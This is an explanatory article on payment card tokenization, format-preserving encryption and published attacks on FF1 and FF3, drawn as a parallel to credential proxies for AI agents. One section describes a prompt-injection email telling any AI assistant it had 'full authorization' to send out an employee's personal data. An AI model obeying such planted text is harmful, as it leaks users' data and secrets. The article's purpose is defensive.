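# Payment card tokenization as a forerunner of credential substitution for AI agents

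## How card payments work and why card numbers were replaced

Payment card tokenization replaces a card number with a stand-in value, called a token, so that a shop can keep records, give refunds and charge returning customers without storing the number. A separate, better guarded system stores the real numbers and supplies one when a payment needs it. Tokenization spread after thieves copied tens of millions of card numbers from the computers of shops and payment companies in the 2000s. Some software developers now use a similar arrangement for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions for a user. An agent often needs a secret key, similar to a password, to use other companies' services. These developers give the agent a harmless placeholder, and another program replaces it with the real key.

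### The path of a card payment

The number that tokens replace is the primary account number, or PAN: the digits, usually 16, that link a card to an account. Suppose a customer buys a £60 pair of shoes from an online shop. Approval typically takes about two seconds. The Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* (2015), a briefing for the US Congress, and Ali, Arief, Emms and colleagues (2017), in *Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?*, describe what happens in them:

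1. The customer, or cardholder, types the PAN, the expiry date and usually the three-digit code from the back of the card into the shop's payment page. The shop is the merchant, and it decides which of these details to ask for.
2. The merchant passes the details to a payment processor, a company that handles card traffic on merchants' behalf.
3. The processor sends the request to the acquirer, which is the merchant's bank.
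4. The acquirer relays it to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, which may run a fraud check.
5. The network forwards it to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. The issuer checks that the account is valid and has £60 available, then approves or declines.
6. The answer travels back along the same route to the merchant.

The issuer later pays the acquirer, minus a fee. The acquirer then deducts its own fee and credits the merchant. American Express acts as the network, the issuer and the acquirer.

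The issuer needs the PAN to find the right account. The other parties mostly pass it along, yet for years many of them also kept it. Dark Reading's *Retailer PCI Rebellion* (2007) reported a Forrester Research survey which found that 81% of merchants retained card data. About 73% kept expiry dates, and 71% kept verification codes, which the card industry's rules forbid merchants to store. The survey was sponsored by RSA, a security vendor that could benefit from alarming figures. Some merchants kept the data because their till software worked that way, and others wanted it for settling disputes with customers.

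### Why a card number is a poor secret

A PAN makes a poor secret because many businesses hold it and it is hard to change. The customer gives the same number to every shop, hotel and subscription service, and any of them may lose it. To change the number, the bank has to issue a new card, which cost about $10 according to an estimate widely used after the 2013 breach at the retailer Target.

A deeper problem is that the PAN both identifies the account and helps to prove that the buyer owns it. In an online purchase the merchant can't see the card, so it has to treat knowledge of the details as evidence of ownership. Ali and colleagues examined the payment pages of 389 of the world's most visited shopping and service sites. Twenty-six asked for only the PAN and expiry date, the minimum for a payment. Another 291 also asked for the three-digit code, and 25 asked for the code and the address.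 The remaining 47 used 3D Secure, an extra check by the cardholder's own bank. At the other 342, a stranger with the right details could pay. No site checked that the name was correct.

Those counts are nearly ten years old, and banks now often ask for a one-time passcode as well. Criminals have adapted by tricking customers into revealing the passcodes. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, puts remote purchase fraud, in which criminals use stolen card details online, by phone or by post, at £423.5 million in 2025. There were almost 3.2 million cases, the most UK Finance has ever reported. Criminals got some of the details by tricking cardholders. UK Finance also names data theft, including hacks of retailers and other third parties, as a major driver of the online losses, and warns that criminals can keep using a stolen batch for months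 or even years. A single stolen number can sell for as little as $5, according to Phillips (2024) in *Tokenization explained*, an article for Mastercard.

### From guarding the numbers to replacing them

The card companies first tried to make everyone guard the numbers better. Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover each ran a security programme, and a shop that accepted all four brands had to satisfy all four programmes, according to the payment processor Worldpay. High-profile breaches and online fraud added to the pressure for a common set of rules. In December 2004 Visa and Mastercard combined their programmes into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS, according to *GS 10 Years Ago*, a retrospective by the trade magazine The Green Sheet, though Worldpay credits five card companies. The standard applies to anyone who stores, processes or transmits card data.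 The PCI Security Standards Council, which the five companies founded, has owned it since September 2006, according to Visa's *Security Standards*.

When the standard came out, a hacker had already broken into CardSystems Solutions, a processor in Tucson, Arizona, that handled at least $15 billion of purchases in a year for about 119,000 merchants. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described the breach in *In the Matter of CardSystems Solutions, Inc* (2006). CardSystems kept the issuers' responses to payment requests, including card data, for up to 30 days, and its databases held up to several million responses at a time. In September 2004 the hacker used an SQL injection attack, which hides database commands in the input to a web page, to install programs on the company's network. The hacker set them to send out magnetic stripe data every four days, starting in November.

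The data stolen from CardSystems covered tens of millions of cards, or 40 million according to the title of Schneier (2005), *CardSystems Exposes 40 Million Identities*. In early 2005 issuers began to find several million dollars of purchases on counterfeit cards, and they cancelled and replaced thousands of real ones. Compliance with PCI DSS became compulsory only on 30 June 2005, about a week after Schneier wrote, so the case is a poor test of the standard, but it is more useful as evidence of the risk of storing card data. The first failing on the FTC's list, ahead of weak passwords and missing defences, was that CardSystems had kept the data in a vulnerable form for up to 30 days.

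In October 2007 David Hogan of the National Retail Federation, the main American retail trade association, wrote to the Council that merchants should not have to store card numbers. Hogan argued that a few banks and card companies could protect the numbers far better than millions of shops could. Hogan also complained that the card companies forced retailers to hold the data for a year or more, a claim Mastercard called "inaccurate and unjustified", as Dark Reading reported. The dispute seems to have arisen partly from confusion about the rules. In a joint announcement with the federation, Visa (2010) stated that it did not require merchants to keep full card numbers once a payment had settled, and that acquirers, the merchants' banks, should not require it either. Visa also urged acquirers to supply merchants with "substitute transaction identifiers or tokens" to use instead.

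A year later, the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Tokenization Guidelines* (2011) defined the main terms. Tokenization replaces a PAN with a surrogate value, called a token, and detokenization converts the token back to the PAN. The vault is the protected store that holds the PANs and their tokens. The guidelines also include the line "If you don't need it, don't store it!", which summarizes the retailers' argument.

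The shoe shop's payment software sends the PAN to the tokenization system once. The system records the PAN in the vault and returns a token, which might look like 7aF1Zx118523mw4cwl5x2, and the shop stores that with the order. If the customer returns the shoes, the shop uses the token to issue the refund without looking up the PAN. A thief who copies the order database gets tokens instead of PANs, and in a well-designed system those tokens are useless anywhere else. The shop may also have fewer computers that must comply with PCI DSS, so even merchants who thought a breach unlikely had a reason to adopt tokens. The card networks later developed tokens of their own, which travel through the payment system in place of the PAN.

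These measures protect stored PANs but do little for a PAN on its way to a first approval. Intruders who began breaking into Heartland, another processor, in December 2007 installed malware on its payment processing system and stole more than 130 million card numbers, according to a Department of Justice indictment.

### AI agents and the keys they carry

In an AI agent, a language model continues the text it receives, and the surrounding program turns parts of that continuation into actions, such as opening a page or sending an email. The context window is the text that the model can take into account at one time. It contains the user's request, the developer's instructions, and whatever the agent fetches, much of which strangers wrote.

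The agent needs credentials to act on other services. The most common is an API key, a long random string that a service issues to a customer and requires with each request. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program uses another.) An OAuth access token lets an app use a service such as an online calendar with the user's permission but without the user's password. Most of these are bearer credentials. The technical standard *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) explains that any party in possession of a bearer token can use it. Bearer tokens therefore have the same weakness as the PAN, but to a greater degree, because they don't even come with a separate three-digit code.

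Ordinary software has the same problem. In *Tokenized Tokens*, the hosting company Fly.io points out that most of the secrets its applications use are bearer tokens, which an application must read into memory to use. An attacker who takes over the application can read them too.

With an agent, the attacker may not need to break in. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a web page, email or file so that a model reading it does something its user never asked for. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 example, a bland office email about a restructuring. The email included text claiming that any AI assistant had "full authorization" to take an employee's name and address from the mailbox and submit them to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails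 on a related subject. If the agent's context had contained an API key, an attacker could have used the same sort of email to request it.

Prompt injection resembles the SQL injection attack on CardSystems, since in both cases a machine takes an outsider's data for a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of a request is command and which is data. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that developers cannot draw that line in a language model. A model only predicts the next unit of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it, so developers may never stop prompt injection completely. OpenAI has also conceded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as quoted in Fortune (2025).

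OpenAI reports that most attacks on ChatGPT try to send secret information from a conversation to a third party, and that the model refuses in most of the cases OpenAI knows of. The company also expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist such manipulation better than a person would. But a single leak is enough to compromise a bearer key, and an agent may read thousands of strangers' documents. If the key never enters the context window, the model cannot reveal it, even when deceived. An attacker might still get the agent to misuse the key through the program that holds it, and some payment tokens have the same problem.

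### The shared idea

Fly.io built a small proxy, a server between its main application and outside services, to handle its own secrets. The application holds each secret only in encrypted form and sends it with the request. The proxy, which alone has the key, decrypts the secret, puts it into the request and forwards the request. Fly.io called the proxy Tokenizer because the method resembled what payment processors do with card numbers. Credential proxies for AI agents use the same idea.

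The name is apt but the vocabulary is a trap, because "token" has three meanings here:

- In payments, a token is a value that stands in for a card number. The bare word has this meaning from here on.
- An OAuth access token is nearly the opposite. It is a real credential, the thing that needs hiding.
- A language-model token is a unit of text, often a word or a piece of one, and has nothing to do with security.

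In both card payments and AI agent systems, an untrusted party works with a stand-in for the card number or credential, and a trusted party swaps in the real value at the boundary. The untrusted party may be honest, but even a well-meaning shop or agent can lose the data it holds.

```
UNTRUSTED PARTY          TRUSTED PARTY              RECIPIENT
holds the stand-in  -->  swaps it at the       -->  gets the
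                         boundary                   real value

merchant            -->  vault service         -->  processor
(token)                  (token becomes PAN)        (PAN)

AI agent            -->  credential proxy      -->  online service
(placeholder)            (placeholder becomes       (API key)
                         API key)
```

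## Kinds of token and the formats they take

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Tokenization Product Security Guidelines* (2015) allow a token to replace the primary account number (PAN) or other card data. A token's security depends mainly on nobody being able to work out the PAN from the token alone, so the token doesn't have to be secret.

The Council also describes a stricter test with two imaginary attackers. One has only tokens, while the other can choose any PAN and see its token, or choose any token and see its PAN. Both try to guess the hidden digits of the PAN behind a token neither has seen. If the second attacker does any better, the system fails, because the known pairs of PANs and tokens reveal something about other people's cards.

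Tokens can differ in four main ways: whether anyone can turn them back into PANs, whether a card gets the same token every time, who issues them, and whether they look like card numbers.

### Reversible and irreversible tokens

A token is reversible if any party has a technical means of recovering the PAN from it, and irreversible otherwise. A service that promises never to return a PAN therefore still issues reversible tokens if its system could return one.

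Merchants often need reversible tokens. When the shoe shop charges a returning customer, the issuer still needs the PAN, so somebody has to be able to recover it from the token. Acquirers may also need PANs for money-laundering checks. The tokenization system either looks the PAN up in a vault or decrypts the token with a secret key, and some hybrid products combine the two.

The PCI Security Standards Council divides irreversible tokens into two classes. One class, authenticatable tokens, is made with a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to perform but infeasible to reverse. If a customer makes a warranty claim without a receipt, the shop can run the card number through the function again and compare the result with the token from the original sale. A match shows that the card is the same, without the shop having stored its number. If the function is a hash, a standard type of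 one-way calculation, it also needs a secret key. Otherwise a thief could run it on every plausible card number and look for matches.

A non-authenticatable token can't be linked to any particular PAN. It can still be useful for some old programs that won't run unless the card number field contains a valid-looking, mostly unique value. Filling the field with such a token can be cheaper than replacing the program.

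Irreversible tokens must not copy any digits from the PAN, because every copied digit leaves fewer to guess. The Council wants the chance of guessing the PAN correctly to be below one in a million.

### Single-use and multi-use tokens

A single-use token typically represents one transaction. A multi-use token represents a card, and the tokenization system returns the same token whenever it receives that card's PAN. The PCI Security Standards Council drew this distinction in 2011 and left merchants to choose between the two based on why they keep tokens.

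If the shoe shop uses multi-use tokens, a customer who buys shoes in March and boots in October has the same token on both orders. The token hides the card number but still shows that both orders came from one card, so the shop can build up a purchase history even if the customer never opens an account. With single-use tokens, each order has a different token, and the shop can't link the two orders from the tokens.

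*Industry Perspectives on the Evolution of EMV Payment Tokenization* (Pandy and Crowe, 2018), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, describes how merchants used the PAN to link a customer's transactions for loyalty schemes, returns, disputed payments and fraud scoring. A multi-use token can also link them, but this creates a privacy risk. A thief who copies the order database can see which orders came from the same customer, and a name on any one of them may identify that customer.

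Some vault services let merchants choose whether a card gets the same token every time. VGS, a company that stores sensitive data for other businesses, calls its tokens aliases. Its documentation page *Aliases* describes a setting called fingerprinting, which gives a card number the same alias each time it is submitted. With the setting off, a card submitted twice gets two different aliases, and VGS can exchange either one for the PAN. Aliases in VGS's persistent storage last until the merchant deletes them, so an alias can be reusable and still be hard to link to other purchases. PCI Proxy's *Token Formats* describes a service that makes every alias unique but also returns a separate fingerprint of the card. A merchant could give that fingerprint to its fraud team and leave it out of the order database.

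Merchants can also lose the ability to link purchases made with the same card when they would rather keep it. Phone wallets such as Apple Pay use network tokens, and one card can have a different token on each device. Pandy and Crowe give the example of a husband who buys something with his phone. His wife returns it without a receipt, using the same card on her own phone. The shop receives a different token and can't find the sale, so it typically offers store credit instead of a refund to the card.

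The card networks connect all the network tokens for a card through an identifier called the Payment Account Reference, which can't be used to make a payment. EMVCo, the standards body that the card networks own, suggests using it for loyalty schemes and for transit systems where a passenger taps in with a phone and out with a card. Merchants were less enthusiastic when Pandy and Crowe interviewed them. The reference has 29 letters and digits, and many merchants' systems had room only for a 16-digit number.

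### Who issues the token

In an answer on its website, *What is the difference between 'acquiring tokens', 'issuer tokens', and 'Payment Tokens'?*, the PCI Security Standards Council sorts tokens by where they come from:

- **Acquiring tokens** come from the merchant, its acquirer or a company working for the merchant. The customer presents the PAN first, and the token replaces it afterwards. Each provider uses its own design. The shoe shop's token is of this kind, and so are VGS's aliases for card numbers.
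- **Issuer tokens**, better known as virtual card numbers, come from the customer's bank. Companies use them for business spending, among other things. According to Visa, a virtual card number typically works only once.
- **Payment tokens** come from providers registered with EMVCo, and are the network tokens that phone wallets use. The customer presents the token in place of the PAN, so the merchant and acquirer never receive the PAN. A network token can work for many purchases, but its provider can restrict it to a particular merchant or device.

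The Council's documents don't quite agree about what an acquiring token can do. The website answer rules out new authorizations but allows recurring payments and payments with a stored card. The 2015 guidelines allow acquiring tokens as "part of the authorization process", including for stored cards. The documents may differ only in wording, since the token can't travel to the issuer by itself, but a processor can accept it, find the PAN and request a payment. Braintree's *Luhn-10 Valid Tokens to Replace Credit Card Numbers and Simplify PCI Compliance*, a post from a payment processor, describes tokens that merchants use to charge cards in this way. Whether a token can start a payment matters for security, because a thief may want one that can even if it never reveals the PAN.

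### A worked example

VGS's *Card Security Code Alias Test*, part of a training workshop, shows two very different formats in one payment. The trainee fills in a payment form with the card number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the expiry date 03 / 30 and the security code 737. VGS replaces some of the values on the way to the merchant's server, which receives:

```
card-number:           4111118052331111
card-expiration-date:  03 / 30
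card-security-code:    tok_sandbox_bt1okrcfHzkEkcErBaet2m
```

The alias for the card number keeps the first six digits, 411111, and the last four, 1111, but changes the middle six from 111111 to 805233. The alias also passes the Luhn check, which websites and tills use to catch mistyped card numbers. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

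```
Card    4 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1
Counts  8 1 2 1 2 1 2 1 2 1 2 1 2 1 2 1   total 30

Alias   4 1 1 1 1 1 8 0 5 2 3 3 1 1 1 1
Counts  8 1 2 1 2 1 7 0 1 2 6 3 2 1 2 1   total 40
```

The 8 in the alias, for example, doubles to 16 and counts as 7. Changing any single digit would make the total invalid, so the check is good at catching typing errors. It does not prevent fraud, because anyone can do the sum and one random number in ten passes.

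An opaque string replaces the security code and does not keep its three-digit format. A three-digit alias would be impractical because only 1,000 exist. The alias also has to be short-lived. In 2011 the PCI Security Standards Council wrote that its rules did not permit tokenization of security codes, citing the requirement that restricts their storage. VGS typically stores the codes with a preset expiry time and states that this complies with PCI DSS.

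VGS replaces only the fields the merchant tells it to replace. In an earlier step of the workshop, VGS's *PAN Alias Test*, the trainee sets a rule for the card number (PAN) alone, so the server receives an alias for the PAN but the real security code, 737.

### Why make a token look like a card number?

Some tokens are made to look like card numbers mainly because old software expects that format. One Braintree merchant wanted to remove card numbers from an ageing system. The only place to put a token was the field that had held the card number, and the system rejected any value that failed the Luhn check. Braintree's usual tokens were short random strings, so they didn't fit. The merchant's support staff also needed to see the last four digits of each customer's card. Braintree built a generator for tokens that passed the check, began with the card's first digit and ended with its last four.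 This let the merchant stop handling card numbers without rebuilding the system.

Keeping the last four digits of the card number in a token lets a customer recognize the card on a receipt. The leading digits are the bank identification number, or BIN, which identifies the issuer. Some merchants' software uses the BIN to route payments and would break if the token began with random digits.

Keeping a card number's first six digits in the token may no longer be enough to identify the issuer. In *What's in a Number?*, a presentation for the PCI Security Standards Council, Sutcliffe (2022) explains that a 2017 revision of the international numbering standard lengthened the BIN from six digits to eight, as the number of issuers grew and the supply of BINs shrank. In the VGS example, the first eight digits change from 41111111 to 41111180, so software that looks up eight digits could find the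 wrong issuer or none.

Every real digit in a token also helps someone trying to reconstruct the PAN. A token that keeps the first six and last four digits leaves six unknown, or a million combinations, and the Luhn check cuts those to 100,000. Other records can reduce the number further. In Sutcliffe's example, one system keeps the first eight and last four digits of a card number, and another keeps the first ten and last two. Anyone who sees both records is missing only two digits, and only ten combinations of those pass the Luhn check. The 2015 guidelines therefore advise against storing tokens beside shortened PANs that show digits the tokens don't.

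### Telling tokens from card numbers

A token that closely resembles a card number can also mislead the merchant. In the workshop example, 4111118052331111 appears in a field called "card-number", and an employee reading the database cannot tell that it is an alias. A scanner that searches for stray card numbers will probably flag it, since such tools commonly look for strings of the right length that pass the Luhn check.

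Mistaking a real PAN for a token is more dangerous than the reverse, which wastes time. If a tokenization system fails and lets real PANs through, they look like the expected tokens. The PCI Security Standards Council warned in 2011 that merchants might not notice the fault and might leave those PANs unprotected. It therefore asks that every tokenization product include a method for distinguishing tokens from PANs, and that the vendor explain it to merchants. Merchants and their assessors also need this method to establish which computers hold card data. The request has limited force, because the Council's answer to *Which types of tokens are addressed by the PCI SSC tokenization documents?* describes both sets of guidelines as guidance only, and no programme checks products against the 2015 set.

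The distinguishing mark can be part of the token, such as a letter or a reserved range of numbers. It can also be a label attached to the token, provided that the software keeps the two together. VGS offers several formats that show the trade-off:

| Example alias | Luhn check | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| 4111119381251111 | Passes | Nothing in the number marks it as an alias |
| 7858402423279985 | Fails | The total is 86, so it can't be a valid card number |
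| 9914040119524511881 | Passes | It starts with 99 and always has 19 digits |
| 785840aLpH4nUmV9985 | Does not apply | It has letters in the middle |

The easier an alias is to recognize, the less likely it is to fit an old system. Braintree's customer couldn't have used the alias that fails the Luhn check, and a database field with room for exactly 16 digits would reject both of the longer ones. Such a merchant realistically needs an alias that looks like a real card number, along with either a separate label or a tool that checks the vault to identify it as a token. Developers who give AI agents placeholders shaped like API keys face a similar choice.

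Network tokens have to look like card numbers because they travel through the same payment systems. Securosis' *Analysis of Visa's Proposed Tokenization Spec* reports that the specification calls for a format similar to a card number, with 13 to 19 digits that pass the Luhn check. The networks mark these tokens by their leading digits (the BIN). According to the Berlin Group's *Tokenisation* (2016), tokens come from BIN ranges reserved for them, and payment companies' BIN tables flag those ranges. A computer with an up-to-date table can therefore recognize a network token, though a person probably can't.

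Virtual card numbers look so much like PANs that merchants and acquirers are unlikely to know when they have received one, according to the PCI Security Standards Council. A merchant that can't tell the difference has to protect a virtual card number as carefully as any other card number, even if it has already expired.

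## Random tokens in a vault and tokens computed by encryption

A tokenization system can make a reversible token either by drawing one at random and recording which card it belongs to, or by calculating one from the PAN with a secret key or table. Both methods can produce tokens in the same format, so a merchant usually can't tell from a token which method its supplier used. The choice matters mostly when something goes wrong, such as a data centre failing or a thief copying a key.

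### Drawing a token and storing the pair

Suppose the shoe shop sends its supplier the card number 1234 5678 9870 4556, and wants a multi-use token that keeps the first six digits and the last four. A system with a vault would typically take these steps:

1. Search the vault for the PAN, and return the existing token if there is one.
2. Otherwise draw six random digits, say 302718, and put them in the middle, which gives 1234 5630 2718 4556.
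3. Check whether another card already has that token, and draw again if so.
4. Store the PAN and the token as a pair, and send the token to the shop.

When the customer returns, the system looks up the token and reads the PAN stored with it. The PCI Security Standards Council notes that only the pairing has to stay secret, because such a token has no mathematical relationship with its PAN. A stolen token by itself reveals nothing about the PAN except any digits deliberately copied from it. The Council also describes a variant in which the supplier fills a table with random values in advance and assigns them to cards.

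Without the check for duplicates in step 3, two customers would eventually have the same token, and the shop could charge the wrong one. An issuer with ten million cards under one six-digit prefix has about a thousand cards for each possible last four digits. If tokens must also pass the Luhn check, those thousand cards share 100,000 possible tokens. Because of the birthday problem, a duplicate is more likely than not after about 370 random draws.

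### Computing the token instead

A vaultless system keeps no list of cards and can use a secret table instead. For the middle six digits, the supplier shuffles a list of every value from 000000 to 999999. If the entry at position 789870 is 145662, the system replaces 789870 with 145662, and reverses the lookup to recover the PAN. In the talk *Protecting Small Data Items*, Spies, the chief technologist of HPE's data security business, suggests this sort of shuffle for very small fields, with a cipher supplying the randomness.

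A million entries fit in about 2.5 megabytes, and the table stays the same size no matter how many cards are tokenized. A table for all 16 digits would need 10^16 entries, or tens of petabytes, so table-based systems have to work on part of the number at a time.

The other way to make a token is format-preserving encryption, which needs only a short key. In Spies' example, it turns 1234 5678 9870 4556 into 1234 5614 5662 4556. Anyone with the key can reverse the calculation.

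### Copies, delays and stolen keys

Large payment companies run several data centres so that a failure at one doesn't stop sales. With a vault, every centre needs a current copy of the pairs. If two centres receive the same new card in the same second, each draws its own token before the other's pair has been copied to it, and the shop ends up with two purchase histories for one customer. Two centres could also give the same token to different cards. The supplier can prevent shared tokens by reserving a separate range for each centre, but this doesn't prevent split histories. To prevent both, the centres have to agree on a token before either responds, which keeps the customer waiting. If a centre is destroyed before its newest pairs are copied elsewhere, the shop is left with tokens that nobody can turn back into PANs.

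Vaultless systems avoid nearly all of this. Every server with the same key computes the same token, so the servers don't need to communicate with one another, and the key to back up is at most 32 bytes long for the usual ciphers. Ericsson's *Comments on NIST 800-38G* (2025) describes FF1, the main standard method, as several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary encryption modes. But encrypting six digits takes only about 20 runs of the underlying cipher, which is negligible compared with the time to query a database in another building.

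The main drawback of computing tokens by encryption is that a thief with the key and the shop's order database can recover every PAN on a private computer, without sending the tokenization service requests that it might log or refuse. The key also works on copies of the database stolen years earlier, although some of those cards will have expired. A stolen secret table is just as bad. A vault should encrypt its PANs too, but a thief with that key still needs a copy of the vault, which is itself a tempting target.

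Operators of vaultless systems must therefore guard the key closely. The PCI Security Standards Council recommends keeping it in a secure cryptographic device, hardware built to protect keys. The need to guard the key removes some of the convenience of these systems, since each extra site that can compute tokens is another place from which someone might steal it.

### The Feistel structure

Ordinary encryption can produce output too long for a database field designed to hold a 16-digit card number. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used block cipher, works on blocks of 128 bits, and a 128-bit number can take 39 digits to write down. Format-preserving encryption uses AES as a component but returns as many digits as it received.

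Dworkin and Mouha (2025), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, set out how FF1 does this. Their document is a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency whose cryptographic standards much of the industry follows. FF1 and a second method, FF3, both use a Feistel structure, as did DES, a well-known older cipher. The software splits the number into a left half and a right half and then repeats a simple step, called a round:

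1. Feed the right half, together with the secret key, into a scrambling calculation called the round function.
2. Add the result to the left half, and drop any digit that no longer fits.
3. Swap the halves.

Here are two rounds on the middle digits of the example card, with invented outputs for the round function:

```
                Left   Right   Output   Sum
Start           789    870     402      789 + 402 = 1191, keep 191
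After round 1   870    191     655      870 + 655 = 1525, keep 525
After round 2   191    525
```

To decrypt, the software starts from 191 and 525. The left half, 191, was the input to the last round function, so the software can compute 655 again and subtract it from 525. This gives −130, which wraps round to 870. Undoing the earlier round in the same way gives 789870. The round function never has to run backwards, so its designers can make it as hard to reverse as they like. FF1 builds it from AES.

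FF1 has ten rounds and FF3 has eight. Two would be far too few. A proof by Luby and Rackoff, which Spies summarizes, shows that three or four rounds are enough if the round function is good and the attacker sees few enough examples. The limit on examples is roughly the square root of the number of values a half can take. When a Feistel structure encrypts AES-sized blocks, each half has 2^64 possible values, so the limit is about four billion examples. A three-digit half has a thousand possible values, so the guarantee holds for only about 32 examples. The extra rounds in FF1 and FF3 are meant to compensate for this low limit, but the proof doesn't establish how many are enough.

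### The tweak

The round function also takes a value called the tweak, which need not be secret. Changing the tweak changes the whole mapping from numbers to tokens, much as changing the key would.

Dworkin and Mouha explain the tweak's use with a database of 100 million cards. If the system encrypts only the middle six digits, there are a million possible middles, so about 100 cards share each one. With the same tweak for every card, they would all get the same encrypted middle, and a thief who learned the PAN of one could fill in the missing digits of the others. Using each card's ten visible digits as its tweak prevents this. Cards with the same middle then almost certainly get different encrypted middles, so learning one PAN doesn't help the thief find the rest. A plain secret table has the same weakness, unless the visible digits also affect how the system uses it.

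Ericsson objected to "almost certainly". The issuer prefix and the check digit make the visible digits far from random, so cards share them more often than the example assumes. Ericsson also complained that a tweak taken from the card itself always gives the same card the same result, which allows pattern analysis. That is true, but merchants that choose multi-use tokens want the same card to give the same result. A merchant that doesn't want its customers' purchases linked needs either a tweak that changes each time, which has to be stored, or random tokens that the vault replaces frequently.

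### How many card numbers are left to guess

Cryptographers call the set of possible inputs the domain. For six hidden middle digits, the domain has 10^6 members, a tenth of which pass the Luhn check. Newer issuer prefixes have eight digits, so a 16-digit token that keeps the prefix and the last four digits hides only four. That leaves 10,000 combinations, of which 1,000 pass.

| Real digits on show | Hidden combinations | Pass the Luhn check | Time to hash them all |
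|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^16 | 10^15 | 12 days |
| Last four | 10^12 | 10^11 | 100 seconds |
| First six | 10^10 | 10^9 | 1 second |
| First six, last four | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 milliseconds |
| First eight, last four | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 microsecond |

No method of making tokens can lower a thief's odds in the bottom row. A thief who picks one of the 1,000 valid numbers at random has a one in a thousand chance of being right, whether the supplier drew the hidden digits from a perfect random source or encrypted them. The card is protected because the thief normally can't test the guesses except by trying to buy something with each one.

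An unkeyed hash provides that test, since a thief can hash every possible card number and look for matches. The last column of the table assumes a billion hashes a second, a modest rate for one modern graphics card running a common function such as SHA-256. At that rate, a thief who knows none of the digits can try every valid 16-digit number in 12 days, and a single pass finds every such card in the stolen database. Issuer prefixes are widely known, so a real thief would start with those and finish far sooner.

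Adding a different random value, or salt, to each card number before hashing protects it less than it protects a good password. The salts force a thief to search separately for each card, but they are stored beside the hashes, so the thief can still run the search. Many merchants also keep the first six and last four digits, which leaves only six digits of a 16-digit number to guess. At a tenth of a millisecond per card, searching ten million salted hashes would take about 17 minutes. Including a secret key in the hash does prevent this search.

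### The attacks on FF1 and FF3

The attacks on format-preserving encryption are subtler because the attacker doesn't have the key. They start from known pairs of inputs and outputs, as in the PCI Security Standards Council's stricter test. In the figures below, N is the number of values that half of the input can take, so a six-digit number has an N of 1,000.

The first attack came within months of NIST's approval of both methods. *Message-recovery attacks on Feistel-based Format Preserving Encryption* (Bellare, Hoang and Tessaro, 2016) describes how to recover four-bit messages, which have only 16 possible values. The attack needed 2^21 examples (about two million) for FF3 and 2^25 (about 34 million) for FF1, which Bellare had helped to design.

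The attack needs millions of examples to recover a secret with only 16 possible values because the attacker sees just three messages under each tweak, too few to fill in the whole mapping. It compares how a known message and the target encrypt under each tweak. Their outputs differ in one particular way very slightly more often than they would by chance, and the excess becomes detectable over millions of tweaks. The attack therefore needs the same few messages encrypted under all those tweaks. It also needs a known message with the same right half as the target, which would be hard to arrange in practice.

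The data required grows roughly as N^6 for FF3 and N^8 for FF1, since each additional round multiplies it by N. Dworkin and Mouha estimate that for a six-digit middle under FF1, the attacks published so far need at least 2^77 examples, or about 10^23. If the tweak is the card's visible digits, every example is a different 16-digit number, and there are only 10^16 of those, far too few for the attacks to work.

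FF3 had a more serious problem. In *Breaking The FF3 Format-Preserving Encryption Standard Over Small Domains* (2017), Durak and Vaudenay exploited the way FF3 combines the tweak with the round number. An attacker who can choose tweaks can make the round numbers repeat, so that the eight rounds become the same four rounds run twice, and four rounds are weak enough to solve. If N is the number of values half the input can take (1,000 for a six-digit input), the data needed grows only as N^(11/6) and the work as N^5. For six digits, that is about 300,000 inputs and 2^50 operations, which a well-equipped attacker could manage.

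However, the attacker must choose both the inputs and two related tweaks, and submit hundreds of thousands of numbers to the system. If the tweak is the card's visible digits, all those numbers would need to have one of two sets of visible digits, and each set has only 100,000 valid card numbers. The attack would therefore be hard against a service that rejects invalid card numbers and limits the rate of requests, but not against one that encrypts any number under any tweak the caller supplies.

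*The Curse of Small Domains*, a 2018 paper by Hoang, Tessaro and Trieu, removed the 2016 attack's requirement that the known messages resemble the targets. It also let the attacker reuse the same data against many targets, which would suit a thief with a whole encrypted database. With enough targets, the effort per target falls by a factor of about N. The attack is still far from practical against FF1 with six digits.

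Their other result, an attack on a design called DTP, has more bearing on commercial products. DTP was used by the data security company Protegrity and had no Feistel structure. It encrypted each digit by adding a pseudorandom byte, a number from 0 to 255, and keeping the last digit of the sum. Because 256 is not a multiple of 10, 26 of the possible bytes end in each digit from 0 to 5 and only 25 end in each digit from 6 to 9, so some outputs are slightly too common. An attacker who sees the same value encrypted many times under different tweaks can count the outputs and work out the value without any known pairs. A larger domain doesn't help, because the flaw affects each digit separately. The attack fails if the system uses an optional step that scrambles the input first. Protegrity still had a variant of DTP in use at the time and was replacing it with FF1.

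*Attacks Only Get Better* (Hoang, Miller and Trieu, 2019) used the same idea as the 2017 attack on FF3 but made it far more efficient. Recovering encrypted six-digit PINs now took about 2^30 operations instead of 2^50, a millionfold reduction that makes the computation feasible on an ordinary laptop. The attacker still has to get the chosen inputs encrypted.

By then NIST had proposed a repaired version, FF3-1, with a shorter tweak that prevents the round numbers from repeating. Tim Beyne broke FF3-1 as well in *Linear Cryptanalysis of FF3-1 and FEA* (2021). FF3-1 uses one half of the tweak in the odd rounds and the other half in the even rounds. If an attacker holds one half constant and varies the other, a small statistical bias remains after all eight rounds. For six-digit values, an attacker with about 2^24 encryptions (17 million) has an advantage of roughly one in ten at recovering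 half of a message. FF1 uses the whole tweak in every round and doesn't have this weakness.

### NIST's response

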